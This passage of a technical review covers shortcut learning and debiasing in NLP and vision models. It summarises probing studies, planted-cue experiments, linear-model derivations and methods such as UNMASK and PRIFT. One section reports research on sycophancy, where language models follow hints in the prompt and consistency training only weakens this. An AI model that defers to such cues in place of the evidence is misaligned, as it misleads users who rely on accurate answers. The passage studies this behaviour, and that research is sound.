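Six of the seven correlations are positive, but with so few models, none is significant at the 5 percent level. There are also exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularization and DFL with a frozen TinyBERT lowered compression for both overlap and subsequence but improved HANS accuracy. On MNLI, compression for negation rose even in models that did no better on the hard test set.

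A sweep of γ gives better evidence because it varies the strength of debiasing within a single method. When Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4 in DFL, compression increased for both overlap and subsequence. The small case above would predict this, since a larger γ makes overlap a better sign of non-entailment in the reweighted data. A larger γ cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the model with the highest compression, DFL trained jointly with TinyBERT, used γ = 1, and PoE also raised compression.

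### Later methods that improve HANS without exposing the cue

Two later studies repeated the overlap test on BERT-base and added methods of their own. Lyu and colleagues' method, DCT, pulls each example's vector towards those of examples with the same label but a different cue, and pushes it away from those of differently labelled examples that the bias-only model represents similarly. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) introduces InterpoLL, which mixes the vector of an example that a small model classifies correctly with the vector of a same-label example that it misclassifies.

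| Study | Method | Overlap compression | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Ordinary training | 3.29 | 61.2% |
| | Example reweighting | 3.68 | 66.2% |
| | PoE | 3.68 | 67.3% |
| | Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 64.9% |
| | DCT | 2.79 | 68.3% |
| Korakakis and colleagues | Ordinary training | 2.9 | 62.4% |
| | PoE | 3.9 | 69.7% |
| | Confidence regularization | 4.5 | 71.9% |
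| | DFR | 3.0 | 72.3% |
| | InterpoLL | 2.7 | 75.6% |

Both studies confirm that PoE and confidence regularization make overlap easier to recover. They also show that a model can improve on HANS without this side effect. DCT had the best HANS score in its study and clearly lower compression than ordinary training. InterpoLL's compression was within the noise of the ordinary model's. DFR, which retrains only the classifier head, still gained ten points. This agrees with Delbari and Pilehvar's view that much of BERT's failure on HANS lies in the head.

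### Whether it matters that the cue is there

These results could be benign, since a model may have to detect a cue to discount it. For example, a model that checks word order more carefully when two sentences share all their words must represent the overlap somehow, and a probe will find that representation. Lyu and colleagues likewise interpret PoE and similar methods as changing how likely each label is given the cue, not as removing the cue. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves write that greater extractability is "not necessarily a bad trait".

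A cue left in the final vector is a concern because any classifier later trained on that vector can use it. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this, though a fresh probe usually recovers part of the cue. *MultiContrievers* (2024) also gives a reason to worry about the original model, citing earlier work in which language models relied on spurious features that were very easy to extract.

Research on gender bias offers some support for this concern. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) found that compression indicated successful debiasing better than a standard word-association test did, and that it exposed cases of superficial debiasing. In *BLIND* (2022), DFL made gender and race harder to recover, the opposite of its effect on the NLI cues. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language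 Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025), retraining BERT-large on text with altered gender words cut compression for gender from 23.08 to 11.98, while applying extra dropout to an already trained BERT-base raised it from 23.47 to 24.63. A method's effect on compression therefore depends on the cue and the task, and results for overlap may not carry over to gender.

A probe can show that a model encodes overlap but not whether the model uses it, so settling the disagreement would take an intervention. If a debiased model uses the overlap information to discount the shortcut, erasing that information should lower its accuracy on HANS non-entailments. If the information only supports the model's remaining reliance on the shortcut, erasing it should raise accuracy. Mendelson and Belinkov did not run this test, and neither did the two later studies of overlap.

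### Current language models and HEX

Nobody appears to have repeated the probing test on a current language model after debiasing. Korakakis and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with InterpoLL, but measured only their accuracy. The nearest evidence concerns a different kind of cue, a hint in the prompt such as "I believe the answer is B". In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed five families of models that had not been debiased. They found directions in the activations that predict whether a model will follow a hint, and subtracting these directions corrected 7 to 20 percent of the errors caused by following hints.

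Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a hint. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Gemma 3 4B in two ways. Training on the model's answers made it follow hints less, but moved its activations on hinted and unhinted prompts further apart. Training on the activations kept them close. The first result resembles Mendelson and Belinkov's, although a larger distance need not mean that the hint is easier to recover from the activations.

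Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, directly tested whether models still use hints after training to reduce their influence. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four consistency methods, all of which reduced the influence of the hint used in training. They then replaced the activations of a few attention heads known to carry hints to the answer with those from the same prompt without the hint. This corrected 60 to 91 percent of the errors that hints still caused, compared with at most 12 percent for random heads in the same layers. Training had therefore weakened the hint's effect, but the models still used the same pathway. Hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had not learned to distinguish reliable hints from unreliable ones.

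Nobody seems to have run the test on HEX either, including on the encoders that Zhou and Bansal trained with it. HEX's loss does not penalise an encoder for keeping the cue, so there is little reason to expect it to lower compression. HEX might even raise compression, because projecting out the shortcut leaves the model to learn more from the exceptions, much as PoE does. The same methods are also used in experiments with two planted cues, which measure what a model relies on after one cue stops predicting the label.

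## Two planted cues: what a model uses after one is removed

Nobody has a complete list of the cues in a real dataset, so a model that stops using one can start using another without anyone noticing. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets that make such a switch visible. Each has a feature that fully determines the label and two planted cues that tend to agree with the label. The researchers trained BERT with methods that target one of the cues and then measured its reliance on both. Reliance on the targeted cue fell in all 18 cases, and reliance on the other cue rose in 15 of them.

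### Six tasks with a token cue and an overlap cue

Half of the tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences, where BERT's knowledge of English should matter little. The others use pairs of sentences.

| Task | What determines the label | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Greater number | Whether the first sequence starts with the larger number | 5,000 |
| Sum | Whether the first five numbers have a larger sum in the first sequence | 5,000 |
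| Factorization | Whether the first five numbers of either sequence add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13 | 5,000 |
| Lexical inference | Whether two nouns are synonyms or antonyms | 2,808 |
| Logical inference | Whether a list of people makes an "and/or" statement true | 20,000 |
| Commonsense inference | Whether a pronoun refers to a given person | 2,080 |

The targeted cue is a token. In the number tasks, some positive examples contain the number 1 and some negative examples contain the number 2. In lexical inference, sentences follow the template "What the group hate most is the …", but "like" replaces "hate" in some entailments and "love" replaces it in some non-entailments. Because each label has its own token, the absence of a token does not become a cue.

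The untargeted cue is a form of overlap. The two number sequences end in the same number in some positive examples and share their next-to-last number in some negative ones. In lexical inference, each sentence in some pairs begins with "What we think" or "What we believe". The two openings match if the label is entailment and differ if it is not.

To measure reliance on a cue, Ravichander and colleagues took examples that contain it and measured how often BERT predicted the label paired with it in training. They averaged this rate over the correct label and the other cue, so 0.5 means the cue has no influence and 1 means it determines every prediction.

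The experiments tested example reweighting, product of experts (PoE) and confidence regularization, all of which Mendelson and Belinkov had studied with probes. Each method used the probabilities from a bias-only model that relies on the token cue alone and gives each label a probability of 0.5 when there is no token. Researchers rarely have such a precise bias-only model for real data.

### The switch to the untargeted cue

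Each cell gives reliance on the targeted cue, then on the untargeted one, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | PoE | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.986 / 0.534 | 0.501 / 0.590 | 0.502 / 0.603 | 0.525 / 0.587 |
| Sum | 0.978 / 0.606 | 0.499 / 0.904 | 0.499 / 0.627 | 0.590 / 0.563 |
| Factorization | 0.979 / 0.687 | 0.501 / 0.995 | 0.502 / 0.992 | 0.547 / 0.760 |
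| Lexical inference | 0.902 / 0.750 | 0.486 / 0.999 | 0.495 / 1.000 | 0.418 / 0.825 |
| Logical inference | 0.847 / 0.637 | 0.492 / 0.904 | 0.495 / 0.746 | 0.553 / 0.627 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.924 / 0.727 | 0.474 / 1.000 | 0.477 / 1.000 | 0.683 / 0.652 |

Reweighting and PoE look successful if only the targeted cue is measured. On factorization, reweighting lowered reliance on the token from 0.979 to 0.501 but raised reliance on the matching numbers from 0.687 to 0.995. On lexical inference, it lowered reliance on the token from 0.902 to 0.486 but raised reliance on the matching openings from 0.750 to 0.999.

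BERT did not learn the tasks better. On test pairs with neither cue, reweighting left accuracy at 49.9 percent for factorization and lowered it from 67.6 to 67.1 percent for lexical inference. The largest gain for any method on any task was 2.5 points, from PoE on lexical inference.

Confidence regularization lowered reliance on the untargeted cue on the sum, logical inference and commonsense inference tasks. The drop on logical inference was only 0.01, and the paper gives no spread across seeds, so it may be noise. On commonsense inference, both cues kept some influence and accuracy stayed at chance. This method trains a model to be less confident, which may make it less consistent without making it better at the task.

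Ravichander and colleagues repeated the sentence tasks with DeBERTa-large, a bigger and newer encoder, and reported largely similar behaviour. They did not study language models that answer from a prompt.

They did not test HEX either. Zhou and Bansal's bag-of-words model could detect both cues in the sentence tasks, so HEX would target both there. In the number tasks, the model could detect the token but not the overlap cue, because the two sequences share one number whichever label the cue indicates, and only the position of that number differs. Running HEX on all six tasks would show how it treats a cue that the bias-only model can detect and one that it can't.

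### When the targeted cue is the only one

In a second experiment, the token was the only planted cue, so BERT could not switch to another one. All three methods again brought reliance on the token close to 0.5. The table shows accuracy on test pairs without the token.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | PoE | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 86.7% | 95.5% | 95.2% | 79.6% |
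| Sum | 85.3% | 83.2% | 69.8% | 79.0% |
| Factorization | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Lexical inference | 72.1% | 68.4% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| Logical inference | 99.9% | 90.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Commonsense inference | 50.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 50.0% |

Removing the only shortcut clearly helped on greater number, the easiest number task, where reweighting and PoE added more than eight points. Performance on factorization and commonsense inference stayed at or near chance. BERT could not do these tasks with the training data it had, even with the shortcut removed.

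Ravichander and colleagues also measured how hard each task is to learn by description length, which Mendelson and Belinkov had used for probes. For the number tasks, it is about 0.24 bits per test label for greater number, 0.43 for sum and 1.00 for factorization, compared with one bit for guessing. The measure is less useful for the three sentence tasks, for which they used only 476 examples each. All three take between 0.97 and 1.01 bits per label, even though BERT is right on nearly all the logical inference examples and only half the commonsense inference examples.

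The training set also affects which cue a model uses. Ravichander and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in lexical inference data that contained both cues. With more label noise, models trained normally or with confidence regularization relied more on the targeted cue, while those trained with reweighting or PoE relied more on the untargeted one. Models trained after filtering, which deletes every example that contains the targeted cue, relied most on the untargeted cue. Filtering also reduced accuracy the most when the targeted cue was frequent, because it left few examples to learn from. Reweighting and PoE worked better with more data.

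### The weights a linear model learns

A linear model with two cues makes the same switch, and it can be solved by hand. Let the label y and the cues z₁ and z₂ each take the values +1 and −1 equally often. Cue 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, so it agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. Cue 2 has a correlation of 0.6, so it agrees 80 percent of the time. If the cues are independent given the label, their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which comes entirely from the label they both predict.

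Least squares chooses the weights w₁ and w₂ that make w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ as close as possible to y. The solution satisfies

w₁ + 0.48w₂ = 0.8

0.48w₁ + w₂ = 0.6,

which gives

w₁ = (0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.512 / 0.7696 = 0.67

w₂ = (0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.216 / 0.7696 = 0.28.

Suppose we remove cue 1 by withholding it, so that the model has only z₂. The best weight is then the correlation between cue 2 and the label, so w₂ rises from 0.28 to 0.60. Reweighting has the same effect. As in the earlier word-overlap example, the weight 1 − p_b gives the examples where cue 1 is right the same total weight as those where it is wrong. Cue 1 no longer predicts the label in the reweighted data, but cue 2's correlation with the label is still 0.6.

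Another way is to regress cue 1 out of cue 2 and keep the residual, z₂ − 0.48z₁. The residual has a variance of 0.7696 and a covariance of 0.216 with the label, so its weight is again 0.28. In least squares, a feature's weight depends only on the part of it that the other features cannot linearly predict. LEACE produces this residual when it erases cue 1 from the vector (z₁, z₂). HEX has a similar effect with a linear final layer. If its bias-only model outputs z₁ and training minimises squared error, the best weight on cue 2 is 0.28, and the weight on cue 1 can take any value.

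Either kind of removal raises the model's weight on the untargeted cue, cue 2, or leaves it unchanged, because cue 2 carries information about the label that cue 1 lacks.

Removing cue 1 can switch the model's predictions entirely to cue 2 even if cue 2's weight does not change. In the original model, cue 1's weight of 0.67 is larger than cue 2's 0.28, so the sign of the prediction always matches cue 1. On test data where the two cues are unrelated, Ravichander and colleagues' measure would give 1 for cue 1 and 0.5 for cue 2. Once cue 1 is gone, the prediction always matches cue 2, whether its weight is 0.60 or still 0.28, and the measure for cue 2 rises from 0.5 to 1. A cue can therefore score 0.5 before removal even though the model has already learned it, because a stronger cue outweighs it.

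Factorization fits this account closely. BERT cannot compute the feature that determines the label, so after reweighting, the overlap cue is the only useful evidence left, and BERT's predictions match it 99.5 percent of the time.

### Losing the support of the removed cue

The rise from 0.28 to 0.60 depends on using squared error. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses logistic regression under the same assumption that features are independent given the label. Each feature's weight is then its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of how often it agrees with the label to how often it disagrees. Cue 1 gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and cue 2 gets ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Removing cue 1 does not change cue 2's weight.

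The two results agree about the predicted labels. In the least-squares model with independent cues, withholding one cue multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number, which makes the model's scores larger but never changes their sign.

Removing a cue can still make a model fail on examples it used to get right. Suppose the model also uses a task feature that agrees with the label 75 percent of the time and has a weight of ln 3 = 1.10. The table gives the total score for the correct label on examples where this feature is right. The model chooses the correct label if the score is positive.

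| Examples | Both cues in use | After removing cue 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 4.68 | 2.48 |
| Only cue 1 wrong | 0.29 | 2.48 |
| Only cue 2 wrong | 1.91 | −0.29 |
| Both cues wrong | −2.48 | −0.29 |

When only cue 2 is wrong, the original model answers correctly because cue 1 and the task feature together outweigh cue 2. Without cue 1, cue 2 outweighs the task feature and the answer becomes wrong. Someone who tested only these examples would conclude that the model relies more on cue 2, although cue 2's weight has not changed. But the worst score in the table improves from −2.48 to −0.29. Alavi proves that removing more cues never lowers the worst group's accuracy in this model, even as other groups get worse.

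Alavi tested these predictions on photographs of cats and dogs with four planted cues, such as a coloured tint or a border, each of which agreed with the label 95 percent of the time. Alavi removed a cue by giving it a random value in every training image, and tested all 16 combinations of cues. Accuracy on the worst group was zero with ordinary training and 70.9 percent with all four cues removed. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly removed cue had indicated the right label and another cue still indicated the wrong one. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6 percent were in the predicted direction.

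Contrary to prediction, removing a further cue lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups whose misleading cues had all been removed already. Without cues, the network could identify only about 73 percent of the animals, and it had been using the remaining cues to get some of the others right.

### Two shortcuts in pictures of cars

The question Alavi addresses came from image recognition. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) created UrbanCars, in which a network must distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95 percent of the time. Among cars of the same type, whether the background matches is independent of whether the object does.

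A network with ordinary training scored 97.6 percent on images with the training pattern. Li and colleagues also tested four methods that need a label for each cue. Group DRO trains the network to do well on the group where it performs worst, and DI learns a separate classifier for each value of the cue. SUBG discards images until all groups are the same size, and DFR retrains only the last layer on balanced data. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from images with the training pattern to images where one or both cues point to the wrong type of car.

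| Cue labels | Method | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | DI | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Background | SUBG | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Background | DFR | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | Group DRO | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | DI | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
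| Object | SUBG | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Object | DFR | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Both | Group DRO | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Both | DI | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Both | SUBG | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Both | DFR | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

Every method that had labels for only one cue did worse than ordinary training when the other cue was wrong. The largest effect was for SUBG with object labels, where a wrong background lowered accuracy 3.9 times as much as it did with ordinary training. Li and colleagues conclude that making a model rely less on one shortcut makes it rely more on the other.

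However, the figures can be explained without a larger weight on the other cue. If a method removed the background cue completely and left the object cue unchanged, accuracy on images with a wrong object should be the same whether the background is right or wrong. With DI, accuracy on these images falls by 27.0 points when the background is right and 25.2 when it is wrong. With SUBG, the losses are 36.4 and 35.8 points. Both pairs lie between ordinary training's 11.2 and 69.2, as they would if the network had only stopped using the background. Accuracy with both cues wrong also improved in every row, in line with Alavi's result about the worst group.

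The same comparison shows that group DRO and DFR removed less than they seemed to. With object labels, group DRO lost only 0.5 points when the object alone was wrong. But it lost 54.9 points when both the object and the background were wrong, compared with 31.4 when the background alone was wrong. The network was therefore still using the object, which a test that changes one cue at a time can miss.

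Labels for both cues largely solved the problem but lowered accuracy on images with the training pattern, to between 89.0 and 91.6 percent for three of the methods and to 71.1 percent for SUBG. Only one image in 400 of each type of car has both cues wrong, so SUBG, which makes all groups the same size, keeps about 1 percent of the training set.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, does not need shortcut labels for each image, but someone must know what the shortcuts are. It swaps backgrounds and objects between the two types of car, trains a separate last layer for each kind of change, and learns how much weight to give each layer for a given image. Accuracy was 96.7 percent on images that followed the training pattern, and fell by 2.1 points when the background was wrong, 2.7 when the object was wrong and 5.9 when both were.

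Methods that use a network's early mistakes to identify the cue were less reliable, because networks learn the two cues at different times. After one pass through the training data, the ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6 percent of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6 percent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 percent. One such method, JTT, trains a second network with extra weight on the first network's mistakes. When it used the mistakes from the first pass, the accuracy loss from a wrong background shrank to 8.1 points, but the loss from a wrong object grew to 13.3. When it used the mistakes from the second pass, the loss was 23.3 points from a wrong background and 5.3 from a wrong object.

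The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet use watermarks as a cue for cardboard cartons, since many carton pictures in the training set have one. Adding a watermark to test images raised the ordinary network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. Training against either texture or background shortcuts increased this gain to 36 points. But the test set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference is three pictures. Across all 1,000 classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25 to 26 points, about the same as without this training.

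### When removing one cue is enough

Targeting one cue can also remove another if the two overlap heavily. In the least-squares example, let c be the correlation between the cues. With cue 1 in the model, the weight on cue 2 is

w₂ = (0.6 − 0.8c) / (1 − c²),

which falls to zero at c = 0.75. This happens when cue 2 is a noisy copy of cue 1 that matches it 87.5 percent of the time and has no other connection with the label. The number of characters in a text, for example, might predict the label only because it tracks the number of words. Regressing out cue 1 then removes all of cue 2's value as a predictor. PoE would not reward the use of cue 2 either, since the bias-only model already accounts for everything it predicts.

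Withholding cue 1 does not have this benefit. Cue 2 still correlates at 0.6 with the label, so its weight becomes 0.60, and the model can use it in place of cue 1. Whether overlap helps therefore depends on the method as well as the data.

Experiments with edited text also suggest that the range of edits in the training data matters. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied SNLI pairs that people had minimally edited to change the correct label. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited versions of a single type. Compared with training on unedited SNLI data, training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9 to 79.3 percent, but lowered it from 69.3 to 55.0 percent on edits that add or remove a negation.

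Training on edits that replace a whole phrase transferred better, with gains of 1.5 to 4.4 points on single-word replacements, insertions and deletions. Joshi and He think this is because phrase replacement is a broad category that covers other types of edit. Training on these edits still lowered accuracy by two to three points on negations and on number words. The edited features in this experiment are legitimate evidence for the label, so the result shows a model making less use of good evidence that the edits leave out, not switching between shortcuts. But Joshi and He also found that the edited NLI data, which was meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, made the overlap and negation biases worse.

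Removing one cue can also be enough when the task feature is strong. Suppose the task feature in the logistic example agrees with the label 90 percent of the time instead of 75, which gives it a weight of 2.20. With both cues in use, the model still fails when both are wrong, because their combined weight is 3.58. Once cue 1 is removed, the task feature outweighs cue 2 by 0.81, so the model is right whenever the task feature is. Alavi proves more generally that a model of this kind handles every combination of misleading cues if the task feature outweighs the sum of the remaining cues.

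Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing can work when the model is able to do the task. The greater-number task is consistent with this. BERT does it well, and after reweighting, its reliance on the untargeted cue was only 0.590.

Logical inference is a case where this is not sufficient. After reweighting, BERT correctly classified 99.7 percent of the pairs without cues, so it had clearly learned the task. Yet when the overlap cue was present, BERT's predictions followed it 90.4 percent of the time. The task feature predicts the label perfectly in this dataset, so a model that weighted evidence only by how well it predicts the label would not need the cue.

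Whether a network uses a feature also depends on how easily it can detect that feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, for instance, describes earlier work on image features that predicted the label equally well.

In that 2023 paper, networks tended to favour whichever feature a linear classifier could decode most easily before training. Matching phrases at the end of two sentences are much easier to detect than the truth of a long "and/or" statement. In a similar case in Alavi's analysis, neither the task feature nor the remaining cues have any exceptions in the training data. Gradient descent then weights them by their size in the input, so a large enough cue outweighs a perfectly reliable task feature.

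Removing many cues also does not protect against the rest if the cues are independent. Alavi planted eight cues in the cat and dog pictures and removed four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points across the 15 groups in which only the remaining cues mislead. It fell significantly in 11 of these groups and rose significantly in none.

### Social biases in language models

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) reports a related side effect in language models, though without planted cues. The researchers applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They aimed each method at stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, and measured its effect on all four. Two of the methods are projections, which delete a direction in the model's activations that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is".

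The score for the targeted stereotypes improved significantly in 20.6 percent of cases, and scores for the untargeted ones worsened significantly in 31.5 percent. This is weak evidence of substitution, because the score combines a model's preference for stereotypes with its ability to distinguish sensible continuations from unrelated ones. A method that damages general language ability therefore lowers the score on every topic.

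The projections also often failed to reduce the stereotypes they targeted. Deleting the direction from one layer reduced them in 35 percent of runs, and deleting it from the last five layers did so in 42.5 percent. In the other runs, removing the targeted bias cannot explain a worse score on another topic, because that bias did not fall. Chand and colleagues found the largest changes in both directions on the religion test. That test has only 78 examples, so one changed answer moves its stereotype measure by 1.3 points.

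## Removing shortcuts that nobody has named

All the methods so far need someone to name a cue, label it, or choose a bias-only model that can detect it. Other methods assume something general about shortcuts, such as that networks learn them before the task, and remove whatever fits that assumption. Shortcuts that don't fit it stay in the model. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on shortcuts they already knew, so a good score is weaker evidence that the methods remove unknown ones if that knowledge shaped their design or tuning.

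### Weak models as shortcut detectors

In 2020, several groups replaced the hand-chosen bias-only model with a model too weak to learn the task properly. Utama and colleagues trained one briefly on a small sample of the data. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, used a network with few parameters. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer trained a small and a large network together and kept only the large one. The weak model is usually used in product of experts (PoE).

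This approach assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task. That seems true of word overlap in MNLI, since PoE with a small frozen model raised HANS accuracy in Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments. Utama and colleagues did not use HANS for tuning, although overlap was already a well-known cue.

A weak model may find only some of the shortcuts. In the UrbanCars experiments, for example, JTT made the network more robust to one cue and less robust to the other. JTT also relies on misclassified examples. *UNMASK* leaves JTT out of a test on toxic comments because BERT got only about 3 percent of the examples wrong.

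Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *FAIRFLOW*, tested DebiasMask, which uses a weak model to decide which parts of the main model to prune. Averaged over three encoders, it scored 55.0 percent on HANS and PAWS, compared with 53.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. On stress tests for three tasks, it scored 58.7 percent, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning's 60.1.

### Cues written as executable rules

A weak model does not reveal which cue it has found. *UNMASK* instead produces explicit rules and checks whether the classifier relies on them:

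1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A program runs the rules on 5,000 examples. It keeps those associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
3. GPT-4o edits examples so that a rule no longer holds but the correct label stays the same. A different language model checks the label.
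4. A rule counts as a shortcut if these edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.
5. The confirmed rules sort the training data into groups, which a debiasing method then balances or reweights.

On MNLI, this process reduced 625 proposals to ten rules and cost about $10 in model usage. Three rules measure word overlap, six involve negation or words such as "always", and one detects hypotheses much longer than their premises. BERT relied on nine of the rules and RoBERTa on six. Editing pairs to share at most two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15.0 points. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. These figures may overstate the effect of each cue, because an edit often removes several related cues at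 once.

The rule that failed the check on both models matches pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Of the ten rules, it has the strongest association with a label, which the paper cites as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong association. But removing this pattern lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points, about as much as removing negation words did. The test had only 27 edited pairs, too few to reliably detect an effect of that size.

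The check is more convincing on film reviews. Words such as "terrible" and "excellent" predict the rating, but removing them while preserving the reviewer's opinion changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. None of the 13 rules tested on two review datasets counted as a shortcut. Erasing the review cues with LEACE anyway reduced accuracy on one dataset from 92.1 to 72.2 percent.

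The MNLI rules helped with debiasing. A version of PoE that also reweights examples by group raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4 to 65.0 percent and RoBERTa's from 74.5 to 78.6. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised accuracy on the worst of 16 evaluation groups from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. These 16 groups are defined by the label and by which of eight identities a comment mentions. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups reached 70.1 percent.

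MNLI is a poor test of whether the process can discover unknown cues, because the papers on negation and overlap were published years before GPT-4o and were probably in its training data. CivilComments provides some evidence about cues that the rules missed. The ten rules covered six of the eight identities but not "male" or "female". The worst-group score includes comments that mention these two, so accuracy on them must also have averaged at least 71.8 percent. But it may have been that high before debiasing, so this does not show that the method improved it.

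The process cannot find a shortcut that depends on topic or style, because no simple rule can express it. On one set of human preference data, the process rejected all 95 rules it tested. The data may contain no shortcuts, or only ones that simple rules cannot express.

### Describing the cue in a sentence

A cue such as writing style is easier to describe in words than in code. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, propose PRIFT, which encodes a description such as "A text written in the style of Hemingway" and uses the resulting vector v as the direction of the cue. For a text with vector h, the inner product α = h·v measures how strongly the cue is present. PRIFT then computes

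h′ = h − λ(α − ᾱ)v,

where ᾱ is the average of α over all training texts with the same cue and λ sets the strength of the edit. A linear classifier trained on the edited vectors gives extra weight to whichever combination of label and cue currently has the highest loss.

PRIFT can work without cue labels for individual texts by assigning each text to the cue description with the most similar vector. Someone must still write the list of possible cues, so the method infers which texts contain a listed cue but does not discover new cues.

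The projection only makes texts within a group more alike along v, and does not remove the cue in the sense that LEACE does. Within each group, the differences α − ᾱ average zero, so the edit leaves the group's mean vector unchanged. If the group means differed before the edit, a linear classifier can still predict the cue, by the condition that Belrose and colleagues proved.

PRIFT still improved accuracy on the worst group in all four datasets.

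| Dataset | Cue | Ordinary training | PRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Mention of an identity | 57.4% | 74.1% |
| MNLI | Negation | 67.9% | 79.6% |
| Yelp reviews | Style of Hemingway or Shakespeare | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| Beer reviews | Comments on appearance or aroma | 90.0% | 93.0% |

On CivilComments, the projection alone reached 65.8 percent and reweighting alone 63.4, so both seem to contribute. On the beer reviews, each alone did worse than ordinary training, at 82.1 and 70.0 percent, but the two together did better. The paper does not explain this reversal.

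Gao and colleagues also had language models read the training data and write the cue descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions, worst-group accuracy on the Yelp reviews was 90.0 percent, close to the 91.2 percent with handwritten ones. The comparison on CivilComments is hard to interpret because the paper reports the accuracy with handwritten descriptions as 88.1 percent in that comparison, 74.1 percent in the main results and 78.1 percent in the text.

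Every test defines its groups by the same cues that the handwritten descriptions cover. On MNLI, for example, the worst-group score measures reliance on negation but not on overlap. The experiments therefore do not show how PRIFT affects a cue that nobody describes.

### Clusters in place of concept labels

Fan and colleagues needed each document's source or language label to erase that information with LEACE. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, replace these labels with clusters. They group nearby embeddings with the k-means algorithm, choose the number of clusters by how well separated they are, and use LEACE to erase cluster membership instead of source or language. If the clusters match the true sources, the result is identical to erasure with labels. A simpler method deletes only the direction in which the embeddings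 vary most.

The table shows how often a matching document was among a document's ten nearest neighbours. E5-small and MiniLM are embedding models.

| Documents and model | No erasure | One direction deleted | Clusters | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court decisions, three languages (E5-small) | 49.2% | 89.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Swiss federal legislation, three languages (E5-small) | 78.4% | 95.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
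| News articles, four languages (E5-small) | 59.7% | 81.1% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| US Supreme Court cases, three sources (E5-small) | 62.6% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| US Supreme Court cases, three sources (MiniLM) | 69.7% | 69.6% | 71.5% | 74.9% |

Clusters did as well as labels on the two Swiss collections, where language divides the embeddings into clear groups. They helped much less with MiniLM on the Supreme Court cases. MiniLM's clusters matched the three sources with a score of only 0.08, compared with 0.74 for E5-small, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

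As with other linear methods, search results could be good while the information remained. After erasure with true labels on the court decisions, a linear classifier scored 0.577 at identifying the language (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but a network with hidden layers scored 0.923.

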